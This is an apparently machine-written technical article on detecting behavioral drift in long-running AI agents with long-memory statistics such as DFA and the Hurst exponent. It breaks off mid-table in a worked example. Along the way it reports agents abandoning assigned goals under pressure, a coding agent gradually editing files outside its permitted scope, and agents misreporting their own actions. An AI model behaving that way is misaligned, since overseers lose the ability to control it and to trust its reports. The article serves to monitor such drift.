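# Measuring behavioral drift in long-running AI agents with long-memory time series methods

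## Behavioral drift and long memory: the basic ideas

Behavioral drift is a systematic change in how an AI agent behaves over the course of a run. An agent is a language model that works towards an assigned goal by repeatedly choosing an action, such as running a command or placing an order, and reading the result. The full ordered record of one run is its trajectory. To check for drift, researchers compare the agent's later behavior with its behavior at the start of the run, or with a fixed standard such as a written rule.

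Hydrologists and economists developed long-memory methods for time series in which the distant past still affects the present, such as the yearly flow of a river or the volatility of share prices. An evaluator can apply these methods to an agent's trajectory by giving each step a drift score, a number for how far behavior is from the standard. The result may not measure drift, however, because long memory and drift are different properties, and a series can have either one without the other.

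### What can drift

Goal drift occurs when an agent moves away from the goal it was given. *Technical Report* (Arike, Donoway and colleagues, 2025) studied it in a simulated stock market. The system prompt, the standing instructions at the start of the model's input, made the agent a portfolio manager and gave it a goal such as minimizing the carbon emissions of the companies it held. The agent then received news articles and stakeholder emails that pushed it toward profit but never directly ordered it to change its goal. All four models drifted to some degree, although the best agent kept almost perfectly to its goal for more than 100,000 tokens in the hardest setting. Those models date from 2024, and *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026) studies goal drift in newer ones.

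Persona instability is a change in the character, tone or values that an agent displays. *Alignment Drift in Long-Term Human-LLM Interaction* (2026) describes a related change, in which a system's outputs depend increasingly on the conversation history and less on the current message, while still looking helpful and coherent. Users may even like this change because the system feels more familiar and better attuned to them, which makes it hard to detect by asking them.

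Drift can also build up from deviations that are each too small to matter. A coding agent with permission to edit three files might edit a fourth because a fix seems to need it, then move on to a neighboring folder, and hundreds of steps later be working in directories that its instructions ruled out. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) describes this kind of drift as unfolding over hundreds or thousands of interactions with no detectable anomaly at any single step. Both goal drift and persona drift can build up this way. Step-by-step checks are most likely to fail on such gradual drift, and methods that analyze the whole series are most useful for detecting it.

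### A trading agent with a score at every step

Suppose a trading agent like the one above runs for 1,000 steps under a mandate to keep emissions low. The drift score at each step is the share of that step's budget spent outside low-emission stocks, minus the same share in a baseline run without pressure. A score of 0 means that this share is the same in both runs. A score of 0.2 means that the agent spent 20 cents more of each dollar against the mandate than it did in the baseline run.

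This score measures each step separately, whereas the published score from Arike and colleagues pools all the steps so far, dividing total mandate-aligned investment by total budget up to that point. A pooled score moves slowly because by step 1,000 a single bad step can shift it by only about a thousandth. It would look persistent even if the agent's choices at different steps were unrelated, so studying memory requires a separate score for each step. The thousand-step run is also hypothetical; under pressure alone, the agents in the study traded for 30 steps.

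Suppose the score stays around 0.05 for the first 200 steps, rises to about 0.15 and remains there for 300 more, then falls and rises again. Whether the agent is abandoning its mandate depends on what kind of process produces these scores.

### Stationarity, autocorrelation and short memory

A series is stationary when the rules that generate it do not change over time. The usual working definition, given in *Long-Memory Time Series* (Robinson, 2003), requires that the expected value be the same at every step and that the covariance between two values depend only on the number of steps between them. A stationary series can swing widely, as long as its mean and the pattern of its swings stay the same.

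An agent's behavior can only be approximately stationary. At step 1 the agent has almost nothing to read except its instructions, but by step 900 it may have a long record of its own trades, so the two steps start from different conditions. The data can't settle whether the behavior is stationary either. *A brief history of long memory* (Graves, Gramacy and colleagues, 2014) quotes the hydrologist Vit Klemeš, who doubted that mathematics could tell with certainty whether any historical series is stationary.

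The autocorrelation of a series at lag k, written ρ(k), is the correlation between the series and itself k steps earlier. If ρ(10) is 0.5 and the trading agent's score is now 0.10 above its mean, the best linear forecast based on the current score is 0.05 above the mean ten steps from now.

The simplest series with any memory is the first-order autoregressive process, or AR(1):

x(t) − μ = φ · (x(t−1) − μ) + ε(t)

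Here μ is the mean, ε(t) is a fresh random shock, and φ is a number between −1 and 1. Each step keeps a fraction φ of the last deviation from the mean and adds a new shock. The autocorrelation at lag k is therefore φᵏ. With φ = 0.8, 80% of a deviation remains after one step, 11% after ten, and two parts in ten billion after a hundred. The autocorrelations at all positive lags sum to φ/(1 − φ), which is 4 here. Such a series has short memory, meaning that its autocorrelations shrink fast enough to have a finite sum.

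### Long memory

In a long-memory series the autocorrelations shrink as a power of the lag. The standard definition in terms of lags is

autocovariance at lag k ∝ k^(2d−1) for large k, with 0 < d < 1/2

where the autocovariance is the autocorrelation before division by the variance, and d is the memory parameter. With d = 0.3 the exponent is −0.4, so every tenfold increase in the lag multiplies the autocorrelation by about 0.4. That is slow enough for the sum over all lags to be infinite, which is the form of the definition that Graves and colleagues take over from Jan Beran's 1994 textbook on the subject.

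The other standard definition uses frequencies. The spectral density of a series shows how much of its variance belongs to fast cycles and how much to slow ones, and a series has long memory if

spectral density at frequency f ∝ f^(−2d) as f approaches zero

With d = 0.3, cycles of 500 steps have about four times the power of cycles of 50 steps. The power grows without limit as the cycles lengthen, whereas in a short-memory series it levels off. Robinson notes that one definition implies the other only under extra conditions, and Ginovyan (2026), in *Asymptotic behavior of the variance of BLUE*, also warns that they are not equivalent in general. Both definitions hold for the models people usually fit.

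*Long Memory Process* (Lee, 2005) gives the exact autocorrelations of the simplest long-memory model. The table compares them, for d = 0.3, with those of two AR(1) series, one with the same autocorrelation at lag 1 and one that is extremely persistent.

| Lag | AR(1), φ = 0.43 | AR(1), φ = 0.99 | Long memory, d = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.43 | 0.99 | 0.43 |
| 10 | 0.0002 | 0.90 | 0.17 |
| 100 | below 10^(−36) | 0.37 | 0.07 |
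| 1,000 | effectively 0 | 0.00004 | 0.03 |

The AR(1) series with φ = 0.43 and the long-memory series are equally predictable from one step to the next. At lag 100, the correlation in the AR(1) series is effectively zero, while the long-memory series still has a correlation of 0.07. That is small, but the correlations at many long lags are all positive, so they add up. In the middle column, the AR(1) series with φ = 0.99 stays more correlated than the long-memory series until a little past lag 300, then falls below it. "Long memory" refers to the shape of the decay at long lags, and a strongly persistent series need not have it. A run of a few hundred steps covers little of the range of lags where the two decay patterns diverge.

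The model behind the last column comes from Granger and Joyeux (1980), in *An Introduction to Long-Memory Time Series Models and Fractional Differencing*, and independently from Hosking (1981), in *Fractional Differencing*. Ordinary differencing subtracts the previous value from each value in a series. If the result is pure noise, the original series was a random walk, in which every shock has a permanent effect. Fractional differencing applies this operation a fractional number of times, d, using an infinite weighted sum over past values. At d = 0 the series is noise, and at d = 1 it is a random walk. In between, the effect of a shock decays as a power of the time since it occurred. With d = 0.3, a shock of size 1 still adds 0.30 to the series after one step, about 0.07 after ten steps and 0.013 after a hundred. Adding ordinary short-memory terms gives the ARFIMA family of models, in which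 d governs behavior at long lags and the other terms govern behavior at short lags.

When d is 1/2 or more, the series is no longer stationary because its variance is infinite. But Lee shows that shocks still die out eventually for any d below 1, so a series with d = 0.7 recovers from each disturbance even though it has no stable spread. When d is below 0, the series is anti-persistent, which means that it tends to reverse itself. A lecture handout, *The ARIMA(0,d,0) Model*, points out that this can be an artifact of differencing. Differencing a series with d = 0.7 once to make it stationary produces a series with d = −0.3.

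Many papers report the Hurst exponent H instead of d. Harold Hurst, an engineer who spent decades studying how to store the Nile's water, measured how the range of a river's accumulated surpluses and deficits grows with the number of years. He used this range to approximate the height of the dam needed. If yearly flows are independent, the range grows as the square root of the number of years, which gives an exponent of 0.5. Hurst examined 690 series, from river levels to tree rings, and found an average exponent of 0.72, though Graves and colleagues note that his fitting method was faulty and explains much of that result. In the 1960s, the mathematician Benoît Mandelbrot found a stationary process that produces exponents above 0.5 and whose autocorrelations decay as a power of the lag. For stationary series, H = d + 1/2, so the long-memory series in the table has an H of 0.8.

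### Four accounts of a wandering score

We can rule out independent errors, at least for coding agents. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of long-running agents, cites work in which trajectories that end in failure show measurable strain before they fail, so what happens at one step depends on earlier ones. The trading agent's score could still wander in several ways.

An agent's behavior may have short memory. If a trading agent reads a gloomy article about its fund's returns, the article affects the next few trades, those trades affect a few more, and the effect disappears within some tens of steps. An overseer could then treat each lapse as a local event. *Measuring Harness-Induced Belief Divergence in Multi-Step LLM Agents* (2026) reports a somewhat similar pattern. It measures how far an agent's beliefs differ depending on the harness, the software that feeds the model its tools and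 results. The divergence between a plain harness and a structured one was 0.404 over a horizon of one step, 0.494 over eight and 0.479 over twenty, so it did not accumulate steadily. However, the paper compares harnesses with each other, not an agent with its own starting point, and twenty steps are far too few to tell short memory from long.

Under stationary long memory, the score departs from its average for stretches of every length. The agent might spend three hundred steps on one side of its average, with no event to explain it, and then as long on the other. Hurst saw this pattern in the Nile, where long runs of high floods and low floods alternated with no regular timing. For the agent, it would mean that early steps weakly influence late ones while its long-run habits stay the same. Granger and Joyeux showed that long memory can arise from adding up many independent short-memory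 series, if enough of them have φ close to 1. An agent's score could plausibly be such a sum, because some influences on a trade last for a few steps and others, such as a note the agent saved to a file, last for most of the run.

In a random walk, each step starts from wherever the last one ended. The agent treats whatever it did last as normal, and nothing draws it back to the mandate. Drift is equally likely in either direction, but a single run can still end far from where it began. The typical distance grows as the square root of the number of steps, so after 1,000 steps it is about 32 times the size of one shock. The survey of security threats describes a model by Lam and colleagues that treats drift as diffusion, the continuous-time counterpart of a random walk. In their simulations, behavior had diverged significantly after about 1,000 interactions. The survey presents this figure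 only as an order of magnitude, since real inputs may vary much more or less than simulated ones. The trading score is a share of a budget, so it has a floor and a ceiling and cannot follow a random walk forever, but it could behave like one for a long time.

The last possibility is that the mean moves, either by a gradual trend or by a level shift, which is a sudden and lasting jump. The score may have no memory around this moving mean. For example, an agent whose policy has changed might put 15% of its budget into the wrong stocks where it used to put 5%, and waiting will not bring the old figure back. Level shifts may also explain some results from Vending-Bench, an evaluation in which agents run a simulated vending-machine business through more than 20 million tokens. In *The Horizon Gap*'s summary of the results, capable models make a profit in most runs, but every model has some runs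 that enter a "meltdown" loop from which they rarely recover, with no clear link to how full the context window is. These meltdowns look much more like level shifts than slow decay.

### Why a high H is not drift

Drift is a change in the mean of the score, and stationary long memory rules out such a change by definition. Ashley and Patterson (2010) note in *Apparent Long Memory in Time Series* that a process with d between 0 and 1/2 has a constant unconditional mean. A high H therefore does not establish drift. If the trading agent's score has an H of 0.8 and a mean of 0.05, it may stay above or below that mean for long stretches, but on average the agent follows its mandate as closely at step 1,000 as at step 1. Drift also need not raise the true H. If the mean rises steadily from 0.05 to 0.25 with independent noise around it, the agent has drifted badly, yet the score has an H of exactly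 0.5 once the rise is subtracted.

In practice, a slowly moving mean and long memory get confused because both put power at the lowest frequencies, which the estimators use to measure memory. Hydrologists argued over this for decades. Klemeš suspected that a changing mean produced Hurst's exponents, and in 1983 Bhattacharya and colleagues proved that a short-memory series with a suitable trend can reproduce them.

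It may be impossible to tell from a single run whether an agent's behavior is following a trend or fluctuating slowly at random. Ashley and Patterson illustrate this problem with a record of oxygen isotopes from the Atlantic sea floor, which covers more than three million years and shows irregular ice ages lasting 50,000 to 150,000 years. Someone with only 100,000 years of the record would see part of one ice age and call it a trend. They conclude that the distinction is meaningful in practice only to an investigator who can sample the process repeatedly over the same stretch of time.

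Researchers can rerun an agent, which economists and hydrologists cannot do with the histories they study. Arike and colleagues ran each of their evaluations with 20 random seeds. If the average score over many runs climbs with the step number, the mean is moving. If the average stays flat while the runs keep spreading apart, the score behaves like a random walk. If the average stays flat and the spread levels off, the score is stationary, with short or long memory. If runs jump at different moments, as in the vending-machine meltdowns, they split into those that have jumped and those that have not. Reruns do not help an overseer who is watching one deployed agent in circumstances that will not recur.

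### Why the methods might help anyway

It is at least reasonable to look for long memory in an agent. Klemeš objected to Mandelbrot that he could see no physical mechanism that would carry the influence of one year's temperature across centuries, though he allowed that the man-made world might contain such mechanisms. An agent's context window is one. The model reads it before each action, and it can include trades the model made hundreds of steps ago. If a harness deletes old text, we would expect the dependence to weaken beyond the length of text it keeps, unless later steps have passed it on. *A Tale of Two Structures* (Alabdulmohsin and Steiner, 2025) estimates that the text language models produce also has long-range dependence, although its estimates come from older models and short documents.

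The value of d would also matter to an overseer, because it determines whether a deviation fades or persists. After a bad trade, an agent with d = 0.3 returns to its usual behavior on its own, but someone has to correct an agent with d = 1.

The most solid reason is that an evaluator can't tell whether an agent's average behavior has changed without knowing how much the average moves when nothing has changed, and Robinson observes that even this requires an estimate of d. For independent scores, the variance of an average over n steps shrinks as 1/n. Under long memory it shrinks as n^(2d−1), so with d = 0.3 an evaluator needs 32 times as many steps to halve the standard error, compared with four times as many for independent scores. By the formulas in Lee's chapter, the thousand-step run estimates the mean about as precisely as 400 independent observations would if the score is an AR(1) series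 with φ = 0.43, but only about as precisely as 18 would if the score has long memory with d = 0.3, which gives the same correlation from one step to the next. In the long-memory case, the averages of the first 500 and last 500 steps typically differ by about 0.27 standard deviations of the score even when the agent hasn't changed. An evaluator who assumed independent steps would read that gap as more than four standard errors and report drift.

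## Turning an agent's trajectory into a series of numbers

The trading agent's drift is easy to score because its mandate concerns money and every trade has a price. Most agents produce only a log of text, commands and results. Before estimating memory, an evaluator has to decide what to score, how often, and what kind of number to use. Any of these choices can introduce memory into the series that the agent's behavior lacks, or hide memory that it has.

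### The signal

The trading score is a rule-based adherence score, which applies a fixed formula to the agent's actions. The formula always gives the same score for the same actions, so it adds no noise, but it catches only violations that someone wrote a rule for. Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, flagged 65 unsafe actions in 2,518 agent runs, mostly destructive operations on files and databases. A search for suspicious text patterns missed 77% of them. The agent's opportunities to break a rule also vary over a run. If only clean-energy stocks are available for fifty steps, the trading agent scores well regardless of what it would have done if offered an oil stock.

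A judge model, a second language model that rates each step, can catch violations that no rule covers, but judges make many mistakes on long runs. Rahman and colleagues asked six models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, to find the first mistake in each run. The best accuracy was 26.8% on software-engineering runs and 32.3% on computer-use runs, and accuracy fell as runs got longer. Newer models may do better, and finding the exact step is harder than giving a rating. A consistently strict judge does little harm, because drift concerns changes in the score. But if a judge gets stricter as the transcript grows, its scores will show drift in an agent that has not changed.

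An evaluator can also give a reference model the same context at each step and measure how far its probabilities for the next action differ from the agent's. This picks up any change in behavior, harmful or not. But the agent wrote much of that context, which could affect the reference model too. *Inherited Goal Drift* found that trading agents that resisted direct pressure often drifted when given a context in which a weaker agent had already drifted. If the reference model did the same, the measured difference would shrink as the agent got worse. Using a separate baseline run avoids this problem, but even runs with the same setup differ. In *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026), the share of distinct outputs was as high as 1.0 at temperature 0.7, a setting that makes the model's choices fairly random.

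Embedding distance takes less compute. An embedding turns a text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings lie close together, and the score is the distance between the current step's text and the first step's. This distance mostly reflects the topic, so it increases when a coding agent moves from reading a bug report to writing tests, even if the agent is doing exactly what it was asked.

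*Nautilus Compass* (Wang, 2026) instead scores the user's prompts by comparing them with short descriptions of good and bad behavior, so it does not measure the agent's behavior directly. When the descriptions were abstract maxims, the score separated aligned from deviating prompts no better than chance (AUC 0.51, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect). Rewriting the descriptions as concrete first-person sentences, with no other change, raised the AUC to 0.79. Automated messages from the harness also set off false alerts.

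The obvious way to measure persona instability is to ask the agent the same personality questions every so often, but its answers may not reflect how it behaves. *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents* (Zhao, Gao and colleagues, 2026) inferred traits from how 80 models behaved in 27,803 runs and compared them with the models' self-reported personality scores. The correlations averaged 0.11 in absolute value, and self-reported extraversion correlated only 0.07 with energetic behavior. These correlations are across models, so questionnaires might still track changes within one agent, but that would need separate evidence. Repeated questions also enter the agent's context, and a model that can read its earlier answers may simply repeat them, which would look like memory in the series. Asking a copy of the agent and then deleting the copy avoids this.

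Action categories record how the agent works, for example whether a step reads, edits or tests. A change in the mix of actions may be drift or just the next phase of the task. The labels can also be unreliable. *How to Interpret Agent Behavior* (Gao, Sun and colleagues, 2026) presents a taxonomy of 10 actions and 46 sub-actions. Two people applying the 10 actions to sentences from research papers reached a kappa of 0.87, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. When Zhao and colleagues applied the same 10 categories to 56 steps from real trajectories, the kappa between a human and the labeling model was 0.30.

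The last option is to use the model's internal activations. Researchers can find a direction in them that corresponds to a trait such as sycophancy, and project each step's activations onto it. As Wang points out, this requires the model's weights, which rules out closed models. Activations also depend on the text the model is processing, so they can change with the topic.

One score may cover several kinds of drift. *The LLM Proposes, the Executive Disposes* (2026) distinguishes commitment drift, in which the goal drops out of later contexts, from binding drift, in which the goal is still there but the model no longer links it to what it refers to. A score that combines the two adds series that may have different memory.

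### The clock

Most long-memory estimators assume equally spaced values, so the evaluator has to choose a unit of time. It could be a token, an action, a turn (one model output, which may contain several actions) or a session.

The choice of time unit can change the apparent memory a great deal. The AR(1) series with φ = 0.43 and the long-memory series with d = 0.3 both have a correlation of 0.43 from one step to the next. If we average each over blocks of ten steps, the correlation between neighboring blocks is 0.06 for the AR(1) series and 0.51 for the long-memory series. A coarser unit averages away short memory and keeps long memory, which makes the two easier to tell apart, but it reduces a thousand steps to a hundred values. A unit that is too fine makes them harder to tell apart. If the score changes once per action and the evaluator copies it onto each of the action's 200 tokens,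 almost every value equals its neighbor and any agent looks persistent.

*Dynamical Systems Analysis Reveals Functional Regimes in Large Language Models* (2026) uses a token clock to estimate H from activations, in windows of 4 to 32 tokens. A window that short covers at most a sentence or two, so we can infer little from the estimate about an agent's hundredth action.

Another problem with token clocks is that most of the tokens in an agent's records may be old text. In *Persistent AI Agents in Academic Research*, Alzahrani (2026) recorded one researcher's use of a persistent agent over ten months. Of the 694 million tokens in the usage records, 90.5% were context re-read from a cache, and only about 0.5% were output. A clock that counts all tokens would speed up whenever the agent carried more context.

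The number of steps an agent takes per day can also vary. *AutoVend* (2026) describes simulated businesses in which costs accrue and the environment changes whether or not the agent acts. Day 100 might be step 300 in one run and step 900 in another. A weekly cycle in customer demand follows the calendar, but the influence of old text in the context window more likely depends on how many steps have passed.

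Agents' running schedules also have gaps. The AI Village is a public experiment in which AI agents with their own computers pursue shared goals. Binksmith's *How the AI Village works* lists its running time as four hours each weekday, while the AI Village newsletter lists eight, up from fewer in the past. If the series has one value per day, the same lag would cover different amounts of activity in different periods.

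The evaluator has to define what counts as one event. When Alzahrani counted records with the same identifier as one, the agent had 3,999 model completions after May 25. Counting distinct records separately, even when they shared an identifier, gave 12,098, and the correlation between cached context and output length was then close to zero. A sensible default is one value per model output, which is how Zhao and colleagues define a step. The evaluator can then repeat the estimate with a coarser unit to see whether it holds.

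### The form of the numbers

The simplest score is binary. Rahman and colleagues label each step correct or incorrect, and in software engineering they find that a step is wrong 3.0% of the time after a correct step and 40.4% after a wrong one. If only the previous step mattered, the autocorrelation at lag k would be 0.374ᵏ, where 0.374 is the difference between the two rates. It would fall below 0.01 within five steps, so the series would have short memory. However, these rates pool many runs. In a corpus that mixes easy and hard tasks, errors will be more common after errors even if the steps within each run are independent, so the evaluator should compare each step with the average for its run.

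Turning a continuous score into a binary one discards information. If a long-memory series with d = 0.3 follows a normal distribution and we record only whether each value is above the mean, the correlation drops from 0.43 to 0.28 at lag 1, and from 0.07 to 0.04 at lag 100. The correlations still decay at the same rate, so d is unchanged, but it is harder to estimate because the correlations are smaller relative to the noise.

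Categories such as "read", "edit" and "test" have no natural order, so numbering them 1, 2 and 3 makes the autocorrelation depend on an arbitrary choice. Making a separate yes-or-no series for each category is safer, and it also handles steps that have several labels. Such steps are common. Zhao and colleagues' labeling model marked about two behaviors per step.

When a bounded score is near one of its limits, its spread changes with its mean. For example, if an agent spends almost nothing against its mandate, its score has little room to vary. Taking the log odds of the score, log(p/(1 − p)), stretches out values near the limits, but the log odds are undefined at 0, where a well-behaved agent's score may be most of the time.

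The evaluator must also decide how to handle missing values, such as a step where the trading agent makes no trade. Dropping the step brings distant steps closer together, entering a zero counts inactivity as obedience, and repeating the last value creates artificial persistence. Logs can also be incomplete. Alzahrani recovered activity on 280 of 306 dates and could not tell whether the others were idle days or lost data. Zhao and colleagues excluded 698 runs of one benchmark because the logs kept only the final phase of each run. The start of a run is the worst part to lose when studying drift, because later behavior is compared with it.

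Noise in a judge's scores usually makes memory look weaker than it is. If the judge's errors are independent and make up half the variance of the score, they halve the autocorrelation at every nonzero lag. Errors that carry over from step to step can make memory look stronger. The labeling model that Zhao and colleagues used reads the eight preceding steps for context, so neighboring labels share most of their input and could share mistakes.

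### Summing twice

Detrended fluctuation analysis (DFA) estimates H from how far a series wanders within windows of increasing length. As *Analysis of persistent and antipersistent time series with the Visibility Graph method* (2025) sets out, its first step is to subtract the mean and add up the values:

Y(i) = Σ (x(k) − mean of x), summed from k = 1 to i

DFA therefore needs a separate value for each step. If the evaluator enters a series that is already cumulative, such as the total spent against the mandate so far, DFA sums it a second time. For an agent whose choices are independent, the per-step values give an exponent of about 0.5, while the running total gives about 1.5. The higher exponent is correct for the running total, which is a random walk, but it is 1 too high for the agent's choices.

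This mistake is easy to make because many agent scores are cumulative. *E-Commerce Bench* (2026) notes that business simulations judge an agent by its accumulated balance, so an evaluator should use the daily change instead. The pooled score from Arike and colleagues also depends on earlier steps, as does an embedding of the whole transcript so far. An exponent above 1 is a warning sign of a running total, because a stationary series has an H between 0 and 1. Taking the difference between successive values undoes the running total.

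### How long real trajectories are

Most public trajectories are short. The 2,518 runs that Rahman and colleagues analyzed averaged 28 steps on SWE-bench (fixing software issues), 33 on TerminalBench (tasks in a command-line terminal) and 10 on BixBench (analyzing biological data). The longest runs reached 200 steps. *Safactory* (2026) has 10,496 desktop-computer runs that average 15 steps, and a set of web traces in *Automata from Agent Traces* (2026) has a median length of 5 steps. The corpus of Zhao and colleagues averages 34 steps after they removed the shortest runs.

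A 28-step run contains no information about lags beyond 27, which is too short a range to distinguish short memory from long memory. Joining many runs end to end does not help, because the agent starts over at each join.

Some benchmarks run longer. Runs in *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench* (2026) average 239 episodes and 89 minutes. *YC-Bench* (2026) simulates a year at a startup over hundreds of turns. The agent sees only the last 20 turns and a notepad, so earlier turns can affect it only through the notes, the state of the business or the turns in between. *MerchantBench* (2026) has 48 runs of 365 simulated days each. The original Vending-Bench ran for roughly 2,000 messages, according to *E-Commerce Bench*. In *Vending-Bench*, Petersson (2026) reports about 2,000 turns for its successor, compared with 10 to 175 for other well-known benchmarks. Petersson, whose company built Vending-Bench,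 made that comparison with Claude and had not surveyed every benchmark.

The longest public record among these is AI Digest's *AI Village dataset*, which researchers can request. It starts in April 2025 and holds about 1.14 million computer-use turns by 31 agents, an average of about 37,000 per agent. But the operators changed the prompts, tools, memory system and models during that time, and gave the agents about 45 successive goals. AI Digest publishes a dated log of the technical changes and advises reading it before drawing conclusions about behavior over time. It also warns that agents misreport what they did, so scores based on their own accounts are unreliable. Alzahrani's agent produced 51,093 messages in 306 days, but the raw logs contain private material and are not public.

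The amount of detail in the records also limits the choice of signal. *AgentLogs* (2026) offers step-by-step logs from hundreds of thousands of coding sessions on GitHub. It notes that another dataset, TraceLab, removes prompts, tool inputs and agent output. TraceLab therefore has no text for a judge or an embedding model to process. *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (2026), a survey, finds that public datasets still differ in format and in how finely they are annotated, so a score built for one may not work on another.

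### Actions as letters

In *Your Agent Has a Genome*, Deng (2026) writes each run as a string made up of four possible letters: X for exploring, E for executing, P for planning and V for verifying. A run that reads two files, makes a change and tests it becomes X-X-E-V. In 347 runs of one agent system, an execution step was followed by another execution step 68% of the time and by a verification step 2.1% of the time. Runs containing the pattern P-X-P, in which the agent plans, explores and plans again, succeeded 83.3% of the time, compared with 92.5% for all runs.

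The amount of data needed grows quickly with the length of the pattern. Four letters make 16 possible pairs, 64 triples, 256 patterns of four and 1,024 patterns of five. Deng estimates that reliable analysis takes about 300 runs for pairs, 1,500 for triples, 5,000 for patterns of four and 50,000 for patterns of five. By that standard, the P-X-P result is based on too few runs. The estimates are rough because they depend on the length of the runs, which is inconsistent across Deng's tables. One gives a mean of 8.7 steps, while another gives 22.2 before an intervention and 14.0 after it. Larger alphabets need more data. One customer-service dataset in *Automata from Agent Traces* has 42 activities, which make 1,764 possible pairs.

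Counting patterns can show the influence of the last few steps, but it cannot detect an influence from a hundred steps back. Long-memory methods can, because they measure only how strongly a series of numbers correlates with its own past values. As a result, they don't show which action followed which.

### One stretch of trading, coded twice

Suppose the trading agent takes twelve steps. The first row gives its drift score at each step, which is the extra share of the budget spent against the mandate. The second row records a breach at each step where the score is at least 0.10.

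| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drift score | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.03 | 0.65 | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.14 | 0.11 | 0.13 | 0.12 |
| Breach | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The drift score averages 0.12 over both the first six steps and the last six, so by that measure the agent has not drifted. But breaches occur in one of the first six steps and in all of the last six. The lag-1 autocorrelation of the breaches is 0.40. For the drift score it is −0.23, because the one large purchase at step 4 dominates the score.

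Twelve values are far too few to estimate d from either row, but the choice between the rows matters for a series of any length. The drift score is the better measure if the client cares about total emissions, because the size of each purchase then matters, while the breaches are the better measure if the mandate is a rule that the agent must not break. The evaluator should choose before looking at the results, or report both.

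## How the estimators work

Most estimators of long memory measure how large the fluctuations in a series are at different time scales, then estimate H or d from how quickly that size changes with the time scale. Rescaled range, DFA, Allan deviation and wavelet regression compare stretches of consecutive steps. Log-periodogram regression and local Whittle break the series into cycles of different lengths. A full ARFIMA model instead describes the whole series with an equation in which d is one of several parameters.

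### Rescaled range

To use Hurst's method on the trading agent, the evaluator cuts the series of drift scores into windows of s steps. In each window, they subtract the window's mean from every score and keep a running total of the differences. R is the highest value of that total minus the lowest, and S is the standard deviation of the window's scores. The evaluator averages R/S over all the windows, then repeats the process with longer windows. The slope of log(R/S) against log(s) estimates H.

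If high scores tend to follow high scores, the running total climbs for longer before it turns, and R is larger. But short memory also makes R larger. When the scores follow an AR(1) process with φ = 0.43, R in long windows is about 1.58 times what it would be for independent scores with the same standard deviation. The slope returns to 0.5 only once the windows are much longer than the memory.

Lo (1991), in *Long-Term Memory in Stock Market Prices*, corrected for this by changing the denominator. Instead of the ordinary variance, Lo's version uses the long-run variance, which includes the autocovariances at the first q lags:

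long-run variance = variance + 2 · Σ w(j) · (autocovariance at lag j), summed from j = 1 to q

The weights w(j) shrink steadily as the lag grows. The evaluator computes R once for the whole run and divides it by the square roots of the long-run variance and the number of steps. The result is a test statistic, not an estimate of H. A value outside the critical range is evidence against the hypothesis that the series has only short memory. Earlier researchers had reported long memory in stock returns, but Lo applied the corrected test to daily and monthly indexes and found no evidence of it in any index or period.

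Choosing q is difficult because too small a value leaves some short memory uncorrected, while too large a value makes the correction remove the long memory that the evaluator wants to detect. The statistics program gretl can automatically set q in its *ModRS test* to the cube root of the series length, which is 10 lags for a thousand-step run.

### Detrended fluctuation analysis

According to PhysioNet, an archive of physiological recordings and software, DFA comes from a 1994 paper on DNA by Peng and colleagues. They wanted to separate true long-range correlation from the patchiness of DNA, which has stretches of different composition. The procedure below follows *Detecting Long-range Correlations with Detrended Fluctuation Analysis*, by Kantelhardt, Koscielny-Bunde and colleagues.

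1. Subtract the mean from the scores and add them up to get the running total Y(i) from the previous section, called the profile.
2. Cut the profile into windows of s steps. The last few steps may not fill a window, so cut it a second time starting from the end. If N(s) windows fit into the run, this gives 2N(s) windows.
3. In each window v, fit a polynomial p(i) to the profile by least squares and compute the mean squared distance from it: F²(v, s) = (1/s) · Σ [Y(i) − p(i)]².
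4. Average over the windows and take the square root: F(s) = [(1/2N(s)) · Σ F²(v, s)]^(1/2).
5. Repeat for other values of s and plot log F(s) against log s. The slope is the DFA exponent, α.

The number in each variant's name is the order of the polynomial it fits, so DFA1 fits straight lines and DFA2 fits parabolas. Because the polynomial is fitted to the running total of the scores, the trend it removes from the scores themselves is one order lower. A constant score makes the running total a straight line, so DFA1 removes only the average score in each window. DFA2 is needed to remove a steady rise in the scores, but it may also remove some of the drift the evaluator is looking for.

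To see why the slope reveals memory, consider how far the profile typically moves in i steps. If C(k) is the autocovariance of the scores at lag k, then

mean of Y(i)² = i · C(0) + 2 · Σ (i − k) · C(k), summed from k = 1 to i − 1

For independent scores, the sum is zero, so the mean square grows in proportion to i and its root grows as i^0.5. Under long memory, C(k) shrinks as k^(2d−1) and the sum grows as i^(2d+1), so the sum eventually outweighs the first term. The root then grows as i^(d+0.5), which gives α = d + 0.5.

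Under short memory the sum also ends up proportional to i, so α returns to 0.5 in long windows, though it can be much higher in short ones. For an AR(1) series with φ = 0.8, the typical movement of the profile has a slope of 0.81 between 4 and 10 steps, about the same as for long memory with d = 0.3. The slope falls to 0.60 between 10 and 100 steps and to 0.51 between 100 and 1,000. Kantelhardt and colleagues found that DFA places this kind of bend at longer windows than where it truly occurs, and at still longer windows when the polynomial order is higher. An evaluator therefore has to look at the plot as well as the fitted slope.

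Kantelhardt (2008), in *Fractal and Multifractal Time Series*, recommends using windows no longer than a quarter of the series, or 250 steps for a thousand-step run, since longer windows are too few to average. With several runs of the same agent, the evaluator should pool the squared fluctuations F²(v, s) from all of them and take the square root only at the end, because averaging the separate F(s) curves biases the exponent downward at long windows.

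### DFA by hand

Suppose the trading agent's drift scores over eight steps, in hundredths, are 3, 6, 4, 3, 7, 5, 8 and 4. Their mean is 5. The table shows DFA1 applied to these scores with two windows of four steps.

| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 3 | 6 | 4 | 3 | 7 | 5 | 8 | 4 |
| Score minus mean | −2 | 1 | −1 | −2 | 2 | 0 | 3 | −1 |
| Profile | −2 | −1 | −2 | −4 | −2 | −2 | 1 | 0 |
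| Fitted line | −1.2 | −1.9 | −2.6 | −3.3 | −2.1 | −1.2 | −0.3 | 0.6 |
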